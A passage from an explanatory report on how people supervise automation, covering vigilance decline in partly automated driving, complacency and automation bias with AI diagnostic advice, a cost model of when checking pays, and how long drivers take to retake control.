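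Other driving experiments fit the underload theory better. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, people in several experiments reported a lower workload after a partly automated drive than after driving themselves. In one experiment, drivers' engagement also fell more when they used automation. In another, drivers reported more mind wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

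These results conflict less than they seem to, because the drivers had different tasks. Drivers in Greenlee's follow-up had to make a fine judgement every two to four seconds. In many of the experiments in the review, each drive contained only one emergency. The review also cites an analysis of a partly automated vehicle on real roads, whose driver had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles. A motorway driver's task may be closer to these uneventful drives, although a careful driver still has to judge many harmless vehicles between emergencies.

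Perhaps people watch best when they have a moderate amount to do. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which performance declined in an easy task and a demanding one but held steady in one of intermediate difficulty. Researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

### Giving the driver a second task

Researchers can compare overload with underload more directly by giving a supervising driver something extra to do. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 people a 45-minute video of the view from a partly automated car. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and 68 of them crossed the centre line. People had to press a key when they saw one cross.

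One group did nothing else. A second group also answered eight simple yes-or-no questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour, which required looking at something on the right-hand side.

| Group | Hazards detected | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 94.5% | 5.5% |
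| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Questions about the road | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The general-knowledge questions cut misses by more than half. They also reduced the decline in detections, which slipped early in the drive and then held steady in the group that was asked the questions, but kept falling into the third quarter in the other groups. The questions did not keep reactions from slowing, though. Average reaction time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive, and the three groups did not differ reliably.

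Neither simple theory predicted this result. If watching used up a limited capacity, both sets of questions should have made the decline worse, but neither did. If boredom were the only problem, both should have helped, and the road questions should have helped more because they kept people involved in the drive. Mishler and Chen conclude that both mechanisms were at work. They think the road questions relieved boredom but also competed with the monitoring task for visual attention, and the two effects cancelled out.

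That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure the two effects separately. The extra task also required only eight one-word answers in 45 minutes, which can hardly have exhausted anybody, so the result is not evidence that a driver can safely talk on the phone for the whole journey.

The type of extra task seems to matter. Mishler and Chen cite a simulation of air traffic control in which the decline disappeared when people had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. In other experiments, people looked for a rare letter while also doing a verbal or spatial memory task, and their performance declined more than without the second task. The helpful tasks in this research have mostly been brief and occasional, while the harmful ones have tended to run continuously, rely heavily on memory and overlap with the monitoring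 task.

In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while continuously following a moving object in a task based on driving. The decline differed between the two tasks and with the rate at which targets appeared. They also favour a combination of explanations.

### Motivation, interest and feedback

If people stop attending because the task no longer seems worth it, giving them a better reason to attend should slow the decline. Drody and colleagues tested this with a 20-minute task in which a letter appeared every two and a half seconds and people pressed a key if it matched the previous one. They could play a video of a talk about magic and the brain on the same screen whenever they liked. The experimenters told half of them that they could leave early with full credit if they did well enough.

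The researchers reanalysed another team's laboratory results from 157 people, then tested 284 people online. In both studies, the promise of leaving early slowed the decline in hits and the increase in video watching. In the laboratory, the median person without the promise had the video on for about 212 of the 468 letters, compared with 15 for the median person with it. But the promise did not stop the decline. In the online study, motivation fell throughout the task in both groups, though more slowly among those who hoped to leave early.

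Drody and colleagues consider these results, and the way people use media during long tasks, hard to explain by depletion. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the share of people with a video playing rose from about 18% at the start to 37% at the end. They argue that people who were running out of capacity should become less inclined to take on anything extra. A supporter of depletion theory could reply that a video is a rest from a tedious letter task. The online study also excluded 144 of the 428 participants, most or all of them for poor accuracy, so its results may not apply to the people who found it hardest to keep going.

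The evidence on interest is weaker. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students did a ten-minute online task in which they had to press a key for every digit except 3. The task paused 15 times so they could rate where their attention had been, from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). The average rating rose from about 1.4 in the first third to 1.8 in the last, and accuracy fell by 7%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

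Students who later reported being motivated or interested showed a smaller increase in mind wandering and kept a more even response speed, but the decline in their accuracy was not significantly smaller. Schwartzman and colleagues measured motivation and interest without changing either, and students who noticed themselves doing badly may have remembered being less interested. The researchers also point out that their results fit both the executive-control and the opportunity-cost accounts, since each predicts more mind wandering and worse performance over time.

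Feedback gives a sharper test of depletion theory. If the theory is right, seeing a score might make people try harder throughout, but it should not restore an exhausted capacity, so performance should decline just as steeply as without one. Matthew Robison and colleagues report three experiments on this in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. People watched for a 0 among forward and backward Ds. Characters appeared about once a second, each for a twenty-fifth of a second. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, some people saw their accuracy score and the others saw only a countdown, so extra rest could not explain any difference between the groups.

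In the first experiment, 595 students did the task for nine minutes. Without feedback, sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.60 on a standardised scale between the first and last blocks, but with feedback it hardly changed. Part of the benefit was an improvement straight after the first score. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. The 18-minute second experiment, described earlier, gave a similar result.

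In the third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no difference. Some students received scores throughout, some for the first half only and some never, but performance declined to a similar degree in all three groups. These students had done much better on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. When the researchers combined the data, feedback helped people with low reasoning scores most and people with high reasoning scores hardly at all. The researchers suggest that people with high reasoning scores may already notice when their performance slips and correct it themselves. But they had not planned this analysis, and the laboratory had changed along with the students, so this explanation needs a direct test.

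Feedback did not seem to work by increasing motivation. In the third experiment, motivation ratings fell during the task by about the same amount in every group, although feedback had no effect on performance there either. The first two experiments are evidence against a simple form of depletion, in which the decline depends only on how long and how hard someone has worked. A more flexible version could still be correct. For example, performance might fall only when the capacity a person devotes to the task drops below some threshold, and feedback might keep it above that level.

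### The case for a biological limit

Some researchers doubt that motivation can do much to sustain attention. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that biology may set a limit on sustained attention that effort, training and better displays cannot raise very far. It cites evidence that people's ability to perceive faint signals rises and falls rhythmically while they watch, and that even meditators who have trained their attention for years eventually decline on objective tests.

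Their most persuasive evidence comes from people at work. A review of research on military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding jobs found that performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes. Experienced lifeguards' performance declines too, though experience affects how much. These people have strong reasons to pay attention, so indifference is unlikely to explain all of their lapses.

Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a modest effect and that the evidence for a fixed ceiling is not decisive. They make the narrower claim that effort cannot reliably override the decline in attention, which is consistent with the experiments on rewards and feedback. When Drody's participants had something to gain, their attention still declined, but more slowly.

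However, a decline that persists despite motivation does not have to be biological. On the opportunity-cost account, a lifeguard's attention could drift because hours of safe swimming make another look at the water seem less useful, even though a drowning would be terrible. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to keep raising the reward and see whether performance stops improving while people are still missing signals. Drody and colleagues tested only one reward, the chance to leave early.

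Attention does not always decline during important monitoring tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people examining mammograms for signs of cancer, whose sensitivity did not fall over time, and suggest that the high stakes may have helped. Control over the pace may also have helped. Unlike someone watching a radar screen, a person reading a mammogram can usually study the image for as long as necessary, and such control improves performance in laboratory tasks too.

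### How far a laboratory watch resembles driving

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. In his view, experimenters give people a pointless monitoring task that they would never choose, then measure how poorly they perform. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that performance also declines in realistic automated driving and military surveillance. Partial automation also imposes a monitoring task, since drivers have to keep watching the road even when the car is handling it well.

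Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) examined the resemblance in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. They used the most cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s to list 18 features that define a classic vigilance task. In such a task, the person works alone for a long time at something monotonous, without feedback. The signals are rare, brief, hard to see and unpredictable, and they come among many similar events that mean nothing.

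Cabrall and colleagues then looked for these features in 69 tasks from published research on driver vigilance. Of these, 39 were part of driving itself, such as braking for a pedestrian. The other 30 were artificial, such as pressing a button on hearing a tone. The driving tasks had 36% of the classic features on average, and the artificial ones had 64%. They concluded that there was little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the driving tasks researchers used to study vigilance.

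The gap is smaller than those percentages suggest, because the published descriptions were often incomplete. The reviewers could not tell whether a feature was present in 46% of cases for the driving tasks, compared with 13% for the artificial ones. Among the features they could score, the driving tasks matched about 67% and the artificial tasks about 74%. The comparison is also of little use for understanding everyday driving, since 27 of the 39 driving tasks took place in simulators, and in many of them people did the steering themselves.

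The individual features are more informative than the totals. None of the 39 driving tasks clearly had hard-to-perceive signals, and only one clearly required people to compare a signal with something they had to remember. On the road, a hazard usually develops within a scene the driver can still see, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Driving therefore often doesn't rely on memory, which is a necessary condition for a loss of sensitivity under Parasuraman's rule.

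Greenlee's follow-up, by contrast, had a road and a steering wheel but kept much of the structure of Mackworth's clock test. People made the same small judgement hundreds of times, without feedback, about something that vanished almost at once. The results may be a fair guide to hazards a driver can only glimpse, such as a motorcycle passing through a mirror, but are a poorer guide to hazards that stay in view, such as a stopped lorry.

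### What researchers agree on

In *Advances in vigilance research*, a September 2026 editorial for a collection of new papers, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. They consider its cause unsettled after more than 75 years of research, and say that no theory so far accounts for all the evidence. They think attentional control, motivation, opportunity costs, mind wandering, the surroundings and the limits of the brain all contribute, and that progress will depend on working out how these factors interact.

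The editorial favours motivation over depletion as an explanation. It presents the studies by Drody and Schwartzman as evidence that increasing motivation and interest reduces the decline in performance. That is a fair summary of Drody's experiments but too strong for Schwartzman's, in which nobody increased the students' interest and accuracy declined regardless. The editors also have a stake in the debate, since each co-wrote a paper that the editorial discusses and Smilek helped devise the executive-control theory.

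Lupiáñez and colleagues also ask why the mind leaves a task. Mind wandering may help people store memories and think creatively. If so, a driver who drifts off on an empty motorway gains something from it, and the habit will be hard to train away. A theory that combines so many causes could explain almost any result afterwards, as Mishler and Chen explained the results of their road questions. To help someone design a supervisor's job, it would have to predict whether a particular extra task will help or do harm.

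## Why people check reliable automation less

One driver may miss a stopped lorry because 40 minutes of watching have worn down their attention. Another, who is still alert, may miss it because the car has coped with every lorry for a month, so reading a message on the phone seems safe. A rest might help the first driver but would not help the second, who may look up less often after every trouble-free journey.

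In the second pattern, which psychologists call complacency, a person checks an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias, a related problem, is accepting a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The line between complacency and tiredness is blurred, since on the opportunity-cost account of tiredness, the mind also drifts because watching seems to achieve so little. But complacency should depend on how the machine has behaved, so researchers can test for it by changing the machine's behavior while keeping the length of the watch the same.

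### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran such a test with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in two experiments. In the main one, they did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. People were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

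After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose automation's reliability kept changing.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. So the failures were easy to see, and half an hour of watching had not made people unable to see them. People missed more failures when they also had manual tasks to do, which suggests that those using automation of constant reliability had shifted their attention to those tasks.

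This experiment is weaker evidence about reliability than its reputation suggests, because it compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed, and the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. The result fits the idea that people stop checking a machine once it seems predictable, whether or not it works well.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how a system's reliability affects how well people monitor it while flying a simulated aircraft by hand. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as people gained experience with the system. In one of the two studies, people had to detect a single failure in three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. *The Effects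 of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the paper, also reports that people with more trust and confidence in automation were worse monitors overall. Trust may not explain the whole decline, because a more reliable machine fails less often, and people need stronger evidence before they report a rare signal.

### Too much reliance and too little

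In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced two terms for bad decisions about when to rely on a machine. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes another way to define them, by comparing the machine's accuracy with the user's. Disuse then means distrusting a machine that is more accurate than oneself, and misuse means trusting one that is less accurate.

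False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without a fault. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, people will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. They have good reason to doubt each alarm, but if they ignore alarms, they will also ignore the real ones.

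People do not always rely too much on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public responded to advice from an AI system. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, people were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. That comparison depends partly on how often an experimenter makes the advice wrong, but it contradicts the idea that people defer to any machine.

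Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Complacency concerns how people watch a machine, and automation bias concerns the decisions they make with its help. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

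According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow a machine's wrong advice because they overlook the signs of an error, or because they think its judgement is better than their own. Telling a doctor to look at a scan again might help in the first case. It would help less in the second, because a doctor who has seen the evidence may still follow the machine's advice.

### Wrong advice in medicine

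*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

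Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was correct. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the second group did not receive rather than from harm caused by the errors.

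*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
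|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then after seeing an AI system's estimate. The AI's advice moved their estimates across an important threshold, 25% tumour cells, in only 67 of 560 assessments. It corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

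The 7% rate is not directly comparable with the mammogram results because it also covers assessments in which the advice was right. The rate for wrong suggestions alone must be higher. Still, the experts resisted most of the advice that contradicted them, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

In the trials with physicians and radiologists, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that mattered. Users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong so often and start checking it. Users of a system that is wrong once in 500 cases would see far fewer errors and have less reason to suspect the next one.

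### When it is right not to check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency, arguing that a missed error does not prove that somebody checked too little. A person with several tasks cannot watch every display at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. A good supervisor should also look less often at a machine that seldom fails. To demonstrate complacency, researchers therefore have to work out how often a person ought to check, then show that the person checks less than that. The 1993 experiment counted the failures people detected but had no such standard for comparison.

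In a simple version of that standard, a check pays when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the machine has made an error, q is the chance that a check finds it, L is the loss that finding it prevents, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that each error caught saves 1,000 minutes of work later. If the machine errs once in 100 jobs, a check saves 8 minutes on average and costs 5, so it pays. If the machine errs once in 500 jobs, a check saves only 1.6 minutes and does not pay. The break-even point is one error in 160 jobs.

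If a supervisor stops checking the better machine, two errors in every 1,000 jobs will get through, the same number that would get past the checks on the worse machine. Each job also takes 5 minutes less, so the supervisor is not being complacent.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for driving, where a check is only a glance. The 5,000-mile car described earlier needs a rescue about once in 83 hours, and each emergency leaves the driver ten seconds to act. A driver who looked up every five seconds would have at least five seconds to respond. That comes to 60,000 looks for each rescue, and if each look takes one second from something more enjoyable, the driver gives up about 17 hours in total. Avoiding a serious crash is worth far more than that, and would still be worth the 170 hours that a car ten times as reliable would require. A driver who reads a phone for a minute at a time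 is therefore complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, even after a month without trouble.

People respond to the quantities in the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which raises k. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer, and that attitude probably lowered their estimate of p. In Schuler's laboratory experiment, 125 people searched images for threats with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. They learned after each trial whether they had been right, and over time their checking moved towards the level he had calculated to be best.

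Most supervisors do not get such prompt feedback, and an error rate is hard to learn when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, a mathematical study of the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates how much evidence a person needs before it is safe to stop checking. To be 95% confident that a machine errs less than once in 160 jobs, a supervisor would have to thoroughly check about 480 results in a row and find no errors. A month of good results can easily fall short of that, especially if the supervisor skipped most of the checks, since unchecked errors may not appear in the record.

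The formula also assumes that the person who does the check bears the loss from a missed error. The loss often falls on someone else, such as a patient, another road user or the colleague who must repair a programmer's AI-written code. If the supervisor bears only a tenth of the 1,000-minute loss, checking a machine that errs once in 100 jobs saves the supervisor 0.8 minutes per job on average but takes 5. The supervisor is then better off skipping the check, although checking would save everyone together 3 minutes per job. If the error rate is between one in 160 and one in 16, a self-interested supervisor will skip checks that would save time overall.

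An employer can try to correct this by paying a bonus, but the bonus needed may rise as the machine improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the employer can see only whether the final result was right, and pays a bonus when it was. With an error rate of one in 100, a check raises the chance of a right result by 0.8 percentage points. If the supervisor bears none of the loss from an error, the bonus must be worth at least 625 minutes of the supervisor's time to justify a five-minute check. At one error in 500, it must be worth 3,125 minutes. The employer would have to pay it on almost every job, because almost every result is right even without a check.

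Paying for each error caught would be much cheaper, averaging only 5 minutes' pay per check, if the employer could confirm that the error was real. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might reasonably choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, or let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures.

### How a better machine can make the pair worse

As with the crashes of the partly automated car calculated earlier, the rate at which errors get through is

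p × (1 − share caught)

If a machine makes an error in one job in 100 and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, one job in 1,000 has an uncaught error. If the machine improves to one error in 500 jobs but the supervisor, who now checks less, catches only 40%, 1.2 jobs in 1,000 have an uncaught error, 20% more than before. The improvement would have reduced uncaught errors only if the supervisor had still caught more than half of the machine's errors.

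A fall from 90% to 40% sounds like gross neglect, but Lijo's model suggests that most of it could be sensible. In the model, the supervisor chooses how long to check each result. The longer the check, the likelier it is to find an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). The supervisor should stop when another moment of checking costs as much as it can be expected to save, which happens when

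p × e^(−V/κ) = κ / L

The left side is the rate at which errors get through, and the right side does not contain p. A supervisor who knows the machine's true error rate will therefore let errors through at the same rate however good the machine is, until it is good enough to leave unchecked. Up to that point, a better machine saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

The next table applies the model to the two machines, with an average of one minute to find an error and a loss of 1,000 minutes for each error that gets through.

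| Machine and supervisor | Checking time per job | Errors caught | Errors that get through per 1,000 jobs | Checking time plus average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error in 100, best checking | 138 seconds | 90% | 1.0 | 3.3 minutes |
| One error in 500, best checking | 42 seconds | 50% | 1.0 | 1.7 minutes |
| One error in 500, slightly too little checking | 31 seconds | 40% | 1.2 | 1.7 minutes |

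The last two rows differ by eleven seconds. A supervisor who believed that the machine erred once in 600 jobs, when it actually erred once in 500, would make exactly this mistake. Hardly anyone could estimate the rate of such a rare event that precisely, so slightly too much trust is enough for more errors to get through with a better machine.

As the last column shows, the better machine still cuts the total cost by almost half, even with slightly too little checking, because the time saved outweighs the extra errors. If the supervisor's employer pays for both the time and the errors, the employer comes out ahead. But if customers or patients suffer from the errors, they are 20% worse off, and someone else gets the whole saving.

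The constant rate depends on how checking is assumed to work. For example, if the supervisor stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through as the machine improves, even when the supervisor's beliefs are correct. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which checked drafts that another AI had written. When told a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment cannot show how people would behave.

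The evidence that people check reliable automation less is stronger than the evidence on how much less. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. When the aid gave no alarm, a rise of 10 percentage points in how often it was right was associated with a fall of about 9 points in checking. When it gave an alarm, the fall was about 5 points. The figures on checking came from only two or three articles, and laboratory aids are often right only 67% to 80% of the time. If the same linear relationship held for better machines, an improvement from 99% to 99.8% would reduce checking by less than one point, far too little to make the person and machine perform worse together. Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that monitoring of highly reliable systems may fall more steeply, especially as people gain experience.

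In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters judged job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with a more accurate AI made less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a poorer one. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters could have reached 85% accuracy by accepting every recommendation, so it would have been better to remove them from the task than to make them pay attention. Removing the person makes sense where the machine alone does better than a person and machine together, but not for the 5,000-mile car, which would crash far more often than human drivers if nobody supervised it.

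Supervisors can put less effort into checking a machine and still trust it too little, overruling it when it is right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But they still gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy.

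Catch rates are hard to measure precisely for very reliable machines because they make so few errors. A researcher needs roughly 100 errors to measure a catch rate to within about ten percentage points, and a machine that errs once in 500 jobs would have to do 50,000 jobs to produce that many. The fall from 90% to 40% is an illustration, and the studies of people do not show how common such a steep fall is.

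Checking should fall less steeply if each check takes less time or effort. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the rate at which errors get through, as long as the machine still needs checking. A summary that links each claim to its source, for instance, lets a reader check a figure in seconds. It also helps if people can tell which results are doubtful, so that they can concentrate on those. For this reason, Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others to AI that is equally reliable at everything.

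A second trial with physicians tested warnings of this kind. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the design resembled the first trial's, but some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. People could also stop checking the light if it is usually right.

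Withholding the machine's advice when it is unsure carries a similar risk. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Their decisions were correct 50% of the time when they received inaccurate AI advice and 55% of the time when the system withheld its less certain predictions, a small gain given the wide uncertainty around both figures. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

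## Taking over from the machine after watching it

Finding a machine's mistake helps only if the supervisor can then correct it. In an office, that may mean changing a figure, but in a moving car it means a takeover, in which the person takes control back from the machine and may have only a few seconds to do so.

Suppose a partly automated car is travelling at 70 miles an hour towards a stopped lorry that its sensors have missed. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the road, and understand that the lorry is stationary and the car is not slowing down. The driver must then decide whether to brake or steer, move hands and feet to the controls, act, and bring the car back to a steady course.

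The car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. If the lorry comes into view at that distance, the driver must start to brake within about 2.8 seconds, because the car needs about 70 metres to stop even with hard braking on a dry road. If the driver brakes one second later than that, the car will hit the lorry at about 47 miles an hour, unless there is room to steer round it.

A supervisor can respond promptly and still fail to correct the problem. The second mate in Strauch's cruise-ship case took the wheel quickly, but his corrections made the ship swing more and more widely.

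### Situation awareness

People who take over from a machine after only watching it usually understand the situation less well than people who were already in control. The engineer Mica Endsley studied this understanding as "situation awareness", which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a motorway driver might see brake lights ahead, understand that the traffic has stopped and that their own car has not reacted, and foresee a collision in four seconds.

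A supervisor needs this knowledge about the machine as well as the world outside. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, describes an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees when the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the rate they wanted. A pilot who read the number on the display correctly could still misunderstand it without knowing which mode the autopilot was in.

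In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people lose situation awareness when a machine makes decisions for them. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Some people made every decision themselves, some shared the decisions with the program, and some only watched it decide. The program then failed, and everyone had to continue the task without it.

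People who had only watched the program took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked by hand. They knew the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. They had therefore been looking at the display, so simple inattention doesn't explain the delay well. Endsley and Kiris attribute the delay mainly to the change from active to passive thinking. A person choosing a route has to compare the options and work out where each one leads, but a person watching a program choose can see the same information without doing that work.

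Sharing the decisions reduced the loss, which suggests that a supervisor with some real choices to make will be better prepared to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up experiment, found that people recovered worse from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them, but had better situation awareness when it chose between the options. Automation can therefore improve awareness in some arrangements, perhaps by leaving people more time to look around.

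The broader evidence still suggests that automation makes it harder for people to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. More automation improved routine performance, but it left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

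Drivers seem to lose some of their ability to act ahead of events when the car steers itself. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most participants dealt with hazards early when driving by hand. When the car was steering, participants made their first useful manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision.

### How long a takeover takes

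*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning, or the start of a dangerous event, and the driver's first action, such as pressing the brake or turning the wheel. The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The mean of these was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 miles an hour travels 85 metres in that time.

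The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the faster experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, the car gave them a 60-second countdown. People take longer to take over when they are given more time, as the next table shows. These figures come from an earlier review of 25 experiments, quoted by Zhang and colleagues.

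| Time available to take over | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers who are not in a hurry use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. In several experiments, people with very little time responded fast but braked or steered violently, which means a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

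Eriksson and Stanton (2017) published that earlier review in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, and also ran an experiment in which drivers took over when there was no emergency. They asked 26 drivers either to watch an automated car or to read a newspaper in it, and the car occasionally prompted them to take over. The median time to do so was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching and 6.1 for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels 60 to 800 metres. In a University of Southampton press release about the experiment, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers urge designers to plan for this whole range, because a car that allows only for the average driver will leave many people too little time.

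Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds and that drivers have 6 seconds to take over. Suppose also that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and is typical of human reactions. If the standard deviation is 0.75 seconds, about one driver in 600 will be too slow. If it is 1.5 seconds, about one in 23 will be, although the average is the same. In the pooled experiments, conditions that raised the average also tended to widen the spread (the correlation was 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

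Some experiments changed one condition at a time, which makes it possible to estimate its effect.

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or another device | 1.3 seconds slower |
| Having had one's eyes closed | 1.2 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with both hands free | 0.3 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.0 second faster |
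| Hearing or feeling a warning instead of only seeing it | 1.4 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of warning each come from five studies or fewer. The effect of holding a device is better established and large enough to matter. In the lorry example, a driver who would otherwise have stopped just in time would hit the lorry at about 54 miles an hour if delayed by 1.3 seconds.

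Real drivers are likely to be slower than the 2.72-second average. In most of the experiments people took over more than once, so they had some practice, whereas a driver's first real emergency may come after months without one. People who never responded had no takeover time, so they did not raise the average. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a warning, which a Level 2 driver must be ready for. But only five of the studies used a real car, and people may respond faster when the danger is real.

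### Seeing the danger and not acting

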